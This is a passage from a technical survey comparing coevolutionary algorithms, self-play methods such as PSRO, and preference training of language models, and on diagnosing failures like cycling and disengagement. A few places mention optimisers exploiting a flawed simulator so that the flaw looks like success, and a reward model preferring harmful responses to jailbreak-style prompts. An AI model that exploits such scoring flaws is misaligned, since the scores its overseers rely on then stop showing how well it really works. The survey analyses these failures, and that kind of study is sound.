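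Since the Simplified version also worked, the split seems to account for much of the difference from Vanilla. The evidence is weak in places, with only five runs per algorithm and many separate significance tests. The global progress figures also relied on reference opponents from the end of the run under test, so they have the same limits as any single-run record.

### Four algorithms on equal terms

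*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), from the same Italian research institute, reports a larger comparison that includes a version of this algorithm, now called Generalist. The task is again a chase between simulated round robots, in an arena three metres square. The prey's wheels can turn slightly faster than the predator's. A predator scores higher the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

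All the algorithms improved the robots' neural networks in the same way. They made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, tested each copy against ten opponents, and moved the parent in the direction that the results favoured. They differed in where the opponents came from:

- Archive stores the best robot of every generation and draws opponents from the store at random.
- Maxsolve* limits the store to 25,000 robots. It removes robots whose results against opponents from ten stages of the run are never better than another robot's.
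- Archive* evolves ten separate lineages that contribute to one shared store, which makes the opponents more varied.
- Generalist keeps no store. Every 20 generations it picks ten of its 80 parents and the ten opponents that do best against them, then evolves copies of those parents. A copy replaces one of the worst parents only if it does better against the full set of opponents.

Each algorithm had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so each run included at least 75 million chases. The step count included the steps Generalist used for validation, which is important for a fair comparison.

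In a master tournament over the course of the runs, all four algorithms made historical progress overall, and later robots mostly did better than earlier ones against future opponents. Only Generalist improved at every stage. The other three sometimes got worse, but less often than they improved. The final robots from Archive and Maxsolve* did steadily better against older opponents only over the last four of ten stages. Archive*'s final predators did so over only the last three stages, and its final prey over the last five.

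The researchers then took the best predator and the best prey from each run, and had all 40 predators chase all 40 prey.

| Algorithm | Average score of its predators | Average score of its prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the others for both predators and prey. Archive* beat Archive, and the difference between Maxsolve* and Archive was not significant. If the significance tests counted all 400 pairings of a method's ten champions as independent results, they would overstate significance, as Yo and de Jong's did. The gap in the averages is large, though, and two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other algorithms.

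The comparison also includes a cross-test, which measures how much better one method's predators score against another method's prey than against their own method's prey. For Generalist predators and Archive prey, the difference is 0.12. Both scores come from the same predators, so a positive difference, although listed under "predators", is evidence that Generalist's prey are harder to catch. The table of averages is easier to interpret because all the predators in it face the same 40 prey.

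*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* explicitly aims for the highest average, and the averages in the table are a suitable measure of that goal, with the 40 opposing champions as the distribution of tests. Those champions all came from the four algorithms being compared and have the same body and type of controller. A robot from a different kind of search could pose challenges that none of them had faced.

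The averages are less useful to a designer who cares about the worst case. One of the Generalist predators did well against most prey, but spun harmlessly on the spot when one prey moved back and forth. Without running another chase, the designer could use the grid of 1,600 pairings to rank each champion by its lowest score instead of its average. But that is the lowest of only 40 scores, and a dedicated search for a more damaging opponent might find one that lowers it much further.

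## Choosing the criterion in self-play and in training language models on preferences

Like coevolution, self-play and preference training depend on comparisons between candidates. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or its earlier versions. In preference training, people or other models compare a language model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In both cases, designers have to decide how to combine many comparisons into one goal, and that choice can change which candidate is judged best.

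### A growing set of policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-play method in which this choice is a separate part that a designer can swap. They call it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, such as a neural network that plays poker. The method works as follows:

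1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
2. The program plays the stored policies against one another and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. A rule called the meta-strategy solver reads the table and gives each player a mixture of its stored policies.
4. For each player, the program trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to get as close as it can to a best reply.
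5. The program stores the new policies and returns to step 2.

Changing the rule in step 3 turns PSRO into several older methods. The table shows what each would do in rock-paper-scissors if it started with rock and always found an exact best reply.

| Opponents for the new policy | Name of the method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest stored policy | Iterated best response | Paper, scissors, rock and so on forever |
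| All stored policies equally | Fictitious play | Ever longer runs of each move, with the stored collection approaching a third of each |
| The Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Adds paper, then scissors, and stops at a third of each |

However, changing the rule in step 3 is not enough to meet every criterion. B had the best worst case in the earlier payoff table, but it never has the highest average payoff against a mixture, so a program that finds exact best replies will never add it, whichever rule it uses. With the Nash rule, the program would end with the mixture of A and C. A designer who needs the single candidate with the best worst case has to change the training step as well.

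### Good with partners or good with strangers

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with independent learning, in which each player treats the other as part of its surroundings. One test was laser tag, where two players score by hitting each other with light beams. On a small map, independent learners that had trained together scored 30.4 points between them, while pairs drawn from separate training runs scored 20.0. On a larger map, the total fell from 20.2 to 5.7.

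A parallel version of PSRO lost much less, with totals falling from 28.2 to 26.6 on the small map and from 18.7 to 15.9 on the larger one. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether agents are scored with their training partners, which favors independent learning, or with strangers, which favors PSRO. In two other games, which needed little coordination, neither method had much trouble with strangers.

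Lanctot and colleagues found a similar split in a simplified poker game with six cards. They measured how much the players could gain in total by switching to best replies, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. They also measured winnings against a fixed set of opponents. A version of fictitious play ended closer to equilibrium, but PSRO won more against the fixed opponents.

The best value of even a minor setting depended on the goal. The researchers made the solver spread part of each mixture evenly over all the stored policies, because a policy that trains only against equilibrium play gets no practice in situations that such play never reaches. Spreading 40% of the mixture worked best for getting close to equilibrium, and 10% worked best for beating the fixed opponents.

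The size of the payoff table limits how many players and policies the basic method can handle. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and a million for six, and each entry needs enough games to give a reliable average. The parallel version avoids storing the table by estimating the mixtures during training, which makes it less exact.

### Language models that write the players

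Digital Red Queen, the experiment described earlier in which a language model wrote Core War programs, is similar to PSRO but simpler. Kumar and colleagues don't compute a payoff table or an equilibrium. Instead, each new program fights the past champions in one shared battle. At every time step, the surviving programs split a fixed number of points equally, so a program scores well by staying alive and eliminating the others.

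The researchers measured success by the share of 317 human-written programs that a champion could beat or draw with one on one. Both the opponents and the format differed from training, where a program could do well in a shared battle by surviving while the others destroyed one another. That strategy wouldn't help in a duel. Even so, the two scores broadly agreed, and champions improved against human-written programs whether they had trained against only the latest champion or the full history of champions.

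A longer history did reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles in which three champions beat one another in a circle. Training against up to ten past champions produced 77% fewer of these cycles than training against only the latest, as the comparison of PSRO rules would suggest. Some cycles remained, so someone who wanted a Nash equilibrium would still have to play the stored champions against one another and compute a mixture.

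Other researchers have put language models inside PSRO. Kumar and colleagues cite Bachrach and colleagues, who generated checkers players this way, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) is about using language models to generate policies that people can interpret. The designer still has to choose the mixture of opponents when a language model replaces the training step.

### Five raters and three responses

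In preference training, people's votes replace the results of games. Suppose five people rank three responses to a prompt, labeled A, B and C (unrelated to the candidates in the earlier tables). From best to worst, three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
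| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C, but A beats each rival by three votes to two. If we remove C, A still beats B and now also has the higher average, 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Either answer can be defended. Two of the five people rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. But B's lead depends on C, a response that nobody ranks first.

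### What a reward model learns

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model that gives each response a single number, u. The model predicts the share of people who prefer response a to response b as

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The developer then trains the language model to give responses with high rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

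In the example, no three numbers can reproduce all the votes. The best fit matches each response's average win rate but mispredicts the individual contests. It puts B about 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

This result depends on which pairs the raters see. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C, the best fit puts A first. Munos, Valko and colleagues make the general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that a reward model depends on the language model that produced the responses in its training data.

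If the pairs come from the language model's own responses, B has the higher reward while C makes up more than 20% of those responses, and A has the higher reward once C falls below 20%. A developer who retrains the reward model while the language model is training can therefore end up with a different target without changing any setting. The target shifts in the same way in coevolution when the mix of tests changes.

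Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant benefit greatly from reading about it. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but users would vote four to one against it.

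Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, including a different voting rule, can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, because the data lack the necessary information. They also show that the reward model normally does rank responses by average benefit if people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to another.

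### Ranking by a low score instead of an average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a change of criterion on real preference data. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They then gave it pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

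When they ranked responses by the average of the range, the model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time. When they ranked by a score near the bottom of the range, with only 1% of the estimated scores below it, the figure fell to 13.4%. The model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% under both rankings.

This is good evidence that the criterion matters, because the data and the trained model were the same. The gain over ordinary practice is smaller, since a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time and was slightly better at judging helpfulness, at 68.2%. The experiment also tested only how the reward models scored responses, and a chatbot trained with them might behave differently.

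### Looking for the Nash answer

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer one to the other. It doesn't have to place all responses on one scale. The goal is the policy π\* with the best guaranteed win rate against any other policy π′:

π\* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This criterion selects the option, or mixture of options, with the best worst case. Because the two sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, a solution is also a Nash equilibrium. In the five-rater example, the answer is always A, with or without C.

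If no response beats all the others, the solution is a mixture of responses. In a version of an example by Munos and colleagues, the responses are a sonnet, a limerick and a haiku. One group of raters (32%) prefers the limerick to the sonnet, a second (34%) prefers the sonnet to the haiku, and a third (34%) prefers the haiku to the limerick. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. The sonnet gets a slightly higher reward than the others, so a language model that only maximises reward will always write sonnets. If the first group grows to 35% and the other two shrink equally, the model will always write limericks.

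The Nash mixture barely changes, going from 34% sonnets, 34% limericks and 32% haiku to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. This argument is reasonable for poems, but less so for a question with one correct answer. The mixture also doesn't match poems to readers, so a person who dislikes limericks will still get one about a third of the time.

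Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original language model, and Munos and colleagues do the same. Their algorithm therefore looks for an equilibrium of the game with this penalty, which can differ from the equilibrium of the game based on preferences alone.

### One model playing against itself

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) look for the same kind of solution, which they call the minimax winner, and prove that a single model can find it by playing against itself. The program samples several outputs from the model, compares them with each other, and uses each output's win rate as its reward.

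This resembles the Borda count, except that each response is compared with the model's own current outputs, whose mix changes during training. Suppose the model in the five-rater example starts by giving all three responses equally often. B has the highest win rate at first, but its advantage shrinks as C becomes rare. Once C falls below 20%, A has the highest win rate and eventually takes over. In the simplest version, each update multiplies a response's probability by e^(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. This is the same formula as Boltzmann selection in Hawk-Dove.

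The proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. The latest policy may keep cycling if people's preferences are cyclic. In the practical version, Swamy and colleagues return the policy that does best on validation data, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to that policy.

In their experiments with three groups of simulated raters whose combined preferences formed a cycle, self-play found the right mixture of options almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually ended with a single option. When the researchers reversed some of the ratings at random, self-play did as well as reward-model training on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

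These were small choice problems and simulated control tasks, not language models. *REBEL* (2024) describes how to apply the method to a language model by sampling at least two responses and using each one's win rate as its reward.

### Changing the opponent for a language model

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text. They varied the opponent, using the model's current version, the model it started from, or blends of the two. A larger language model, PaLM 2, then judged the summaries. The last row of the table shows results for a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

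| Opponent in training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend with a one-eighth weight on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| None (reward-trained) | 99.0% | 50.0% |

An evaluator who tested only against the starting model would choose the reward-trained model, although it loses to the blended version in about 60% of direct comparisons. The blended version also beat every other model in the study and had the highest average win rate, so it would win under both Borda and Nash.

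The choice of criterion doesn't explain the third row. The model in that row trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any other trained model. It may have stopped learning because it already won almost every comparison, which would be a case of disengagement.

These results don't establish that Nash training is better than reward training. Munos and colleagues say that they wanted to show that their method could work in practice, and that a fair comparison would have to consider the quality of the learned preference and reward models. In addition, the judge was a language model, whose preferences may differ from people's.

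A poor preference model can also ruin the result. If it overestimates how much people like long answers, its equilibrium will favour long answers too. Sampling error alone can change the equilibrium. In the five-rater example, 25 random comparisons of A with B would show a majority for B about 15% of the time, and the estimated equilibrium would then be always B instead of always A.

### Rating models without counting copies

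Evaluators face the same choice when they rank finished models. Elo, a rating system from chess, predicts results with essentially the same formula as a reward model, so it also depends on averages. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose an alternative called Nash averaging:

1. Make a table of each program's log-odds of beating each of the others, which are positive if it usually wins and negative if it usually loses.
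2. Treat the table as the payoffs of a game in which two players each choose a mixture of programs. Find the Nash equilibrium, and if there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate each program by its average log-odds against that mixture.

Their example has three programs that beat one another in a circle 99% of the time, like rock, paper and scissors. Each averages zero. If someone enters a second copy of scissors, rock's average rises to 1.15 and paper's falls to −1.15. Nash averaging splits the weight of scissors between the two copies, so every rating stays at zero. It therefore avoids the sensitivity to duplicated tests described earlier for the highest-average criterion.

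The method can also compare programs across tasks, with one player choosing the program and the other the task. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores for 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers conclude that the programs had seemed superior because the collection included too many games that suited them.

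*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an older voting rule, extended from votes to any two-player zero-sum game.

Nash averaging can ignore a lot of information. In the five-rater example, it puts all the weight on A. B and C then get the same rating because each beats A 40% of the time, even though all five raters prefer B to C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a similar objection, that a few tasks can determine the ratings even when much more data is available.

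The same paper objects that ignoring copies leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. If most users want help with programming, including many programming tasks may reflect what they need. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the user loses control over the weights and that the ratings are only as good as the data.

### Redundant prompts on a leaderboard

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use prompts submitted by users and rank models by Elo score. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) study what would happen if developers tried only to maximise that score.

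In their simulation, each model has a level in several skills, and each prompt tests a weighted combination of them. At every step, a new model enters with whatever improvements give it the top rating. With Elo ratings, the models became increasingly specialised in the skills that were most common among the initial prompts. For example, if prompts weight programming at 70% and writing at 30%, a point of programming skill raises a model's average score across prompts more than twice as much as a point of writing skill.

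The researchers then also let new prompts enter, choosing those that best separated the existing models, which made the specialisation worse. When models and prompts instead competed for ratings from a game-theoretic equilibrium, the range of skills stayed broad. However, the simulation measures variety, not usefulness. If real users mostly ask about programming, they may want a model that specialises in it.

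For real language models, Liu and colleagues use a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king gains when people or a judge prefer its model's response, and the prompt player gains when there is a clear preference either way. The rebel's payoff is the reverse of the king's, except that the rebel gets the lowest possible payoff if it chooses the same model as the king.

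Because this game isn't zero-sum, an equilibrium can be hard to compute, and there may be several. In Liu and colleagues' driving example, everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one to use for a rating.

The usual way to choose among equilibria starts from an even spread over all the options, which makes copies matter again. If one option appears nine times and the other once, an even spread gives the first 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore design a measure of spread that counts a group of copies as one option. Their method still takes its preferences from a judge, in this case a version of Google's Gemini. They warn that the judge may favour its own responses, so the ratings are not an objective ranking of the models.

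## Diagnosing a failure: wrong target, weak search or exploited flaw

Very different mistakes can make a coevolutionary algorithm report the same wrong answer. In the earlier payoff table, with candidates A to D and tests t1 to t3, A has the highest average and B has the best worst case. Suppose the designer wants the best worst case, but four separate runs all report A:

- Wrong criterion: the algorithm ranks candidates by their average payoff instead of their lowest.
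- Too little information: the algorithm uses the lowest payoff, but t3 has never appeared. On t1 and t2, A always scores 10.
- Weak search: the algorithm uses the lowest payoff on all three tests, but mutation has produced only A and C. They tie at 0, and A wins a coin toss.
- Flawed game: a programming error gives A 10 points on t3 instead of 0.

Each of the four runs reaches B only with its own repair. Switching the criterion to lowest payoff corrects the first run immediately, but it can't correct the run with the programming error. That error gives A the top score on every test, so all five criteria select A.

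### What should happen after each change

A designer can often tell these faults apart by changing one thing at a time and watching both the internal and the external score.

| Fault | Only the search gets stronger | Only the criterion changes | Only the game or simulator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong criterion | Internal score rises, external score stalls or falls | External score improves | No improvement, because the game was already correct |
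| Too little information | Candidates fit the current tests better, with little external gain | Little improvement, because the missing results are still missing | No improvement |
| Weak or noisy search | Both scores improve | Little improvement | No improvement |
| Flawed game | Internal score rises, external score falls once the search finds the flaw | Candidates that exploit the flaw usually still win | External score improves |

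None of these three changes helps much when the tests carry too little information. Fixing that requires new tests, chosen to distinguish candidates that the current tests can't.

The external score must not share the fault. If the designer computes it in the same faulty simulator, an exploited flaw looks like success.

It is also hard to change only one thing. In a single population of game players, adding players strengthens the search but also changes the opponents each player is tested against. To strengthen only the search, the designer can freeze the current opponents and run a longer search against them.

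A quicker check is to add a good candidate to the population, if the designer has one or can build one by hand. If it scores well and spreads, selection favours the good answer and the search had only failed to find it. If selection removes it, more search won't help. Of the four runs above, adding B would correct only the one with weak search. In the climbing game, a few High players added among partners that choose Middle would soon die out under average scoring.

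The same check helps with Cartlidge's chess example, in which both populations deliberately lose as black. The designer could insert a player that tries to win with both colours. Its opponents have not practised against black players who resist, so it should win more games than the others. If it takes over the population, the search was too weak. If it plays well but scores no higher, the fault is in the opponents or the scoring.

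### Number games, where the true values are known

For most games, nobody knows a player's true quality. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) notes that one can only approximate it, and in different ways. To avoid this problem, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, defined three games in which the players are just numbers, so anyone can compare how well a player seems to be doing with how good it really is.

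Even a game in which the larger number wins can show disengagement. Suppose the candidates are 3, 5 and 7 and the tests are 20, 21 and 22. Every candidate loses to every test, so their payoffs are identical, and switching from the average to the worst case or any other criterion can't separate them.

More search helps only slowly. If mutation moves a number up or down by 1, a lineage typically needs about 200 generations to drift 14 steps from its starting point, and is as likely to drift down as up. Adding 4 and 6 to the tests would separate the candidates immediately, because 3 beats neither, 5 beats only 4, and 7 beats both.

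Disengagement therefore fits the missing-information explanation better than Ficici's. Cartlidge developed a remedy called reduced virulence, which changes the reward for tests so that the most damaging ones no longer automatically do best. It reduced disengagement in both simple and complex problems. The new reward works by keeping tests that can still tell candidates apart, and the criterion for candidates can stay the same throughout. Ficici could still fairly reply that the useful tests disappeared because tests were being rewarded by the wrong criterion.

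Over-specialisation can occur only if each player has at least two numbers. In Bucci's focusing game, a candidate wins if it beats the test on either number. Suppose a player's true value is the sum of its numbers, so an all-rounder (6, 6) is worth 12 and a specialist (9, 0) is worth 9.

| Test | Specialist (9, 0) | All-rounder (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Wins | Wins |
| (7, 7) | Wins | Loses |
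| (9, 5) | Loses | Wins |

With only the first two tests, the specialist dominates the all-rounder, so even the Pareto front excludes the all-rounder, which is the better player. Once (9, 5) appears, each player wins twice and both belong to the front. If the population contains a second copy of (7, 7), the specialist again has the higher average, but the front still keeps both. The failure is initially caused by missing information, and Ficici's explanation applies only after the right test exists.

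### When cycling is a wrong target

The best-known number game creates circular dominance by comparing two players only on the number where they are closer. For example, (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) because they are closer on the first number and 0 is larger than −1. Similarly, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1), and (2, 1) beats (0, 0). An algorithm that replaces its current player with anything that beats it can cycle through these three players forever, although their numbers add up to 0, 1 and 3 respectively.

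If the only tests are these three players, each wins once and loses once, so their averages are equal. Their averages differ if each player instead meets 49 opponents, one for every pair of whole numbers from −3 to 3. A draw counts as half a win, and equal gaps in opposite directions count as a draw. The player (0, 0) then averages 50%, (−1, 2) averages 51% and (2, 1) averages 59%, which is the right order.

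In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, no wider set of tests exists, and only changing the goal to a mixture provides a solution. This example supports Ficici's argument most clearly. The cycle of best replies in the worst-case problem has a similar cause.

Circular dominance doesn't always lead to cycling. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed an algorithm that keeps one player, mutates it, and accepts the mutant if it beats its parent. They proved that this algorithm makes steady progress on average in the game that compares two players on the number on which they are closer.

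To see why, suppose that mutations are spread evenly within a distance of 1 from the parent. Half of the accepted mutations raise both numbers. The other half raise one number but lower the other by more, so the sum falls. On average, the sum still rises by about 0.25 per accepted mutation. In a game won by the larger sum, it would rise by 0.60, so circular dominance slows this algorithm to about 41% of that speed but doesn't stop it.

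Funes and Pujals also studied two harder games. In a "balanced" game, the accepted mutations cancel out, so the player drifts in no consistent direction. Choosing the winner of a tournament among many mutants doesn't help, and neither does accepting only mutants that beat a stored series of earlier players. In a "deceiving" game, the single-player algorithm moves steadily in a direction where later players lose to earlier ones. A large enough tournament or store of earlier players corrects the direction.

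A designer can tell these games apart by how the results change under a stronger search, but not just by seeing later players lose to earlier ones. The comparison is imperfect, because picking a tournament winner changes the selection criterion as well as the amount of search. A mutant must do well against many rivals instead of just beating its parent.

A third result comes from a game with the closer-number rule and a boundary, so a best player can exist in a corner. The algorithm approaches this player but never settles there. Near the corner, most steps that raise both numbers fall outside the boundary, while some that raise only one stay inside it. Funes and Pujals suggest that smaller mutations near the boundary might help. If they do, the search is at least partly at fault.

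### Forgetting and mediocre stable states

Forgetting usually begins when the tests lose information, for example when an archive deletes a test that every current candidate passes. Restoring the test restores the selection pressure without changing the criterion. However, forgetting is a failure only if the designer still cares about that test. If the designer wants a high average score against the opponents met in use, losing an ability that almost none of them require may be worthwhile.

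Mediocre stable states can come from any of the four faults, so they are the hardest pathology to trace to a cause. In the climbing game, the criterion is at fault, because averaging over partners leads to a poor team. A population can also stop at a local optimum, which is a search fault. In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack describe learning as a game among three abstract players, the performer, the infiltrator and the evaluator. They argue that learning can also fail when the players settle into a collusive arrangement that suits them but is far from the best.

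Success may depend more on the environment and the task than on the details of the algorithm. If that is right, a designer could spend months adjusting selection and archives when changing the game would work better. A designer who suspects collusion should first change how rewards are assigned, then check whether the poor outcome persists.

### Othello: better on average or better against strong players?

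Most reports of pathologies come from algorithms that differ in several ways at once. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) kept almost everything fixed. They evolved Othello players, each made up of 64 weights, one for each square. A player looked one move ahead and chose the move that led to the board with the best weighted score.

Five methods used the same mutation, candidate selection and budget of one million games per run. They differed only in the opponents that determined a candidate's score. Each candidate met 50 opponents per generation, or slightly fewer in the one-population method, where the players met one another. In the two-population methods, tests earned credit only for distinguishing between candidates, weighted as in Yo and de Jong's weighted informativeness.

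The researchers ran each method 120 times and took the best player from the end of each run. They first estimated each player's expected score against all players from 50,000 games against players with random weights. They then held a tournament in which the players from each method faced those from the other four methods.

| Opponents used for scoring | Score against random players | Score in the tournament |
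|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Own population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

If the goal is the highest average score against random players, ordinary coevolution falls short by about 6 points. Weak search alone can't explain the gap, since the budget and the mutation were the same. A simpler explanation, which supports Ficici, is that coevolution averaged over its own current opponents, while the external measure averaged over random players.

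Other results fit the mismatch explanation less well. The method that mixed random players with a second population did as well as the method that used random players alone, although only half of its games came from the target distribution. Adding random players to the one-population method also improved its results against strong players, and the mixed version beat the original 53.3% to 46.7% in direct matches. If only the match between criterion and goal mattered, shifting the scoring towards weaker opponents should have made these results worse. Jaśkowski and colleagues call this effect puzzling and speculate that random players help to prevent forgetting.

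The experiment also shows that a goal such as "the best average against all players" can be misleading. None of the 500,000 random players the researchers generated had an expected score as high as 80%. The evolved players scored between about 80% and 86%, so an average over random players is almost useless for predicting how they would do against one another. Players trained only on random opponents did well against weak players but comparatively badly against strong ones. Simione and Nolfi's statement that training on random opponents gave much worse results in Othello may partly reflect a different performance measure.

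Rewarding tests for separating candidates didn't help on its own, and such tests can still come from the wrong part of the game. The method that relied on them entirely came last on both measures, although its differences from the nearest method were too small to be conclusive.

### Does a grid change the search or the target?

Changing where individuals are placed can also change the result, even when the scoring formula stays the same. In *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization*, Pagie and Hogeweg (2001) studied the majority problem, which Yo and de Jong also used, by placing the rules and the test rows on a grid where individuals competed with and met only their neighbours.

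When the program continually mixed all the individuals' positions, the populations cycled. In this kind of cycle, the tests alternate between rows of mostly zeros and rows of mostly ones, while the rules alternate between always answering 0 and always answering 1. The same system evolved good general rules when individuals stayed in place. Mixing didn't change the payoffs, the scoring formula or the selection rule.

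One explanation is that a grid improves the search by preserving variety. Different kinds of rule can survive in different places, and a new type takes a long time to displace all the others. But the grid also affects which tests each rule faces. With mixing, a rule's nine tests are in effect a random sample from the whole population. Without mixing, they come from one neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood has its own distribution of tests, which is part of the criterion when an algorithm scores by averages.

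*An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004) helps to separate the two explanations. The task was to find a formula that matched a target function of two variables to within 0.01 at each of 676 points. The versions differed only in their scoring, and all used the same 50-by-50 grid and the same local selection, crossover and mutation of formulas. Each version had 50 runs of up to 500 generations, and a run succeeded if a correct formula stayed in the population for at least 50 generations.

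| Points used to score a formula | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The nine evolving points nearest to it | 78% |
| All 2,500 evolving points on the grid | 52% |
| Nine points drawn at random | 14% |
| All 676 points, with more credit for points that few formulas get right | 12% |
| All 676 points, weighted equally | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in which evolving points count towards a formula's score. The difference in successes, 39 against 26, is unlikely to be chance, so at least part of a grid's advantage can come from scoring, not just from slower competition. Williams attributes this advantage to points that target the weaknesses of nearby formulas. When all formulas faced all the evolving points, the points repeatedly moved out from the centre and back, apparently because formulas repeatedly lost the ability to solve some of them.

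The last row is strong evidence that not every failure is a mismatch. The algorithm scored formulas on every point, and the exact formula would have had zero error and the best possible score. Yet the algorithm never succeeded, even with about 75 times as many evaluations per formula as the most successful version. Its population lost variety and made only small improvements, and its final formulas averaged about 1,300 elements, compared with about 100 for the best method.

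If someone had planted the exact formula in the unsuccessful runs, it would have scored best everywhere and should have spread, so by that check the fault was weak search. There was also a mismatch in the target, because this version minimised the average error while success required a small error at every point. But the successful versions minimised an average too, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain the failure.

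The starting positions of the evolving points also affected the success rate. When Williams started them all at a single location, as Pagie and Hogeweg had done in an earlier version of the experiment, the success rate was close to the 45% they had reported. Starting them at random locations raised it to 78%, with no change in the scoring rule. Results with randomly drawn points were less consistent between the two studies. Pagie and Hogeweg succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, while Williams succeeded in 7 of 50 and couldn't find the reason for the difference.

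### How useful tests can pull the answer off target

*A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* (Pagie and Mitchell, 2002) returned to the majority problem with rows of 149 cells. Each position on a 30 by 30 grid held one rule and one test row, and each rule was tested on nine nearby rows. A row scored zero if the rule at its own position classified it correctly. Otherwise, it scored higher the further its share of ones was from a half, which encouraged tests that were easy in principle but that the rule still misclassified.

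The researchers looked for what they call particle strategies, in which patterns move along the row and interact to combine information from distant cells. With evolving rows, 86 of 100 runs found one. When the program generated new random rows every generation, only 2 of 100 did. Most runs stopped at a cruder strategy that depends on long blocks. A typical rule of this kind turns every cell to 0 unless the row contains a long enough block of ones, in which case the ones spread.

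Evolving tests exposed this shortcut. Some rows evolved that were mostly zeros but contained a block of ones, which the crude rules misread as a majority of ones. To check how much these blocks mattered, Pagie and Mitchell let only the share of ones evolve and generated a new pattern for each row every generation. The tests' difficulty could still evolve, but misleading blocks could no longer be inherited. The number of successful runs fell from 86 to 23.

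This looks like evidence for missing information, but the version with random rows had another fault. It drew training rows with every share of ones equally likely, while the researchers tested the final rules on rows in which each cell was independently 0 or 1. About 95% of the test rows have between 42% and 58% ones, but only about 16% of the training rows did. That version therefore trained mostly on easy cases that were rare in the final test, so its criterion was wrong as well.

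Far more runs succeeded when patterns could evolve than when only the share of ones evolved, but the successful runs produced less accurate rules. Their best particle rules classified an average of 76% of the final rows correctly, compared with 80% when only the share of ones evolved. Misleading rows helped the search get past the crude strategy, but then seem to have biased the rules towards unusual cases. A designer could try evolving patterns until a good strategy appears and then switching to random rows, though Pagie and Mitchell didn't test this.

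A grid can therefore change both the search and the implemented criterion. To find out how much each change contributes, a designer has to vary the scoring and the competition separately, as Williams did for the scoring. If every effect of a grid counted as a new criterion, Ficici's explanation would be correct by definition.

### Testing Ficici's thesis

If we define the implemented criterion as whatever an algorithm converges to, we can always find it after a run, but we can't use it to explain why the run failed.

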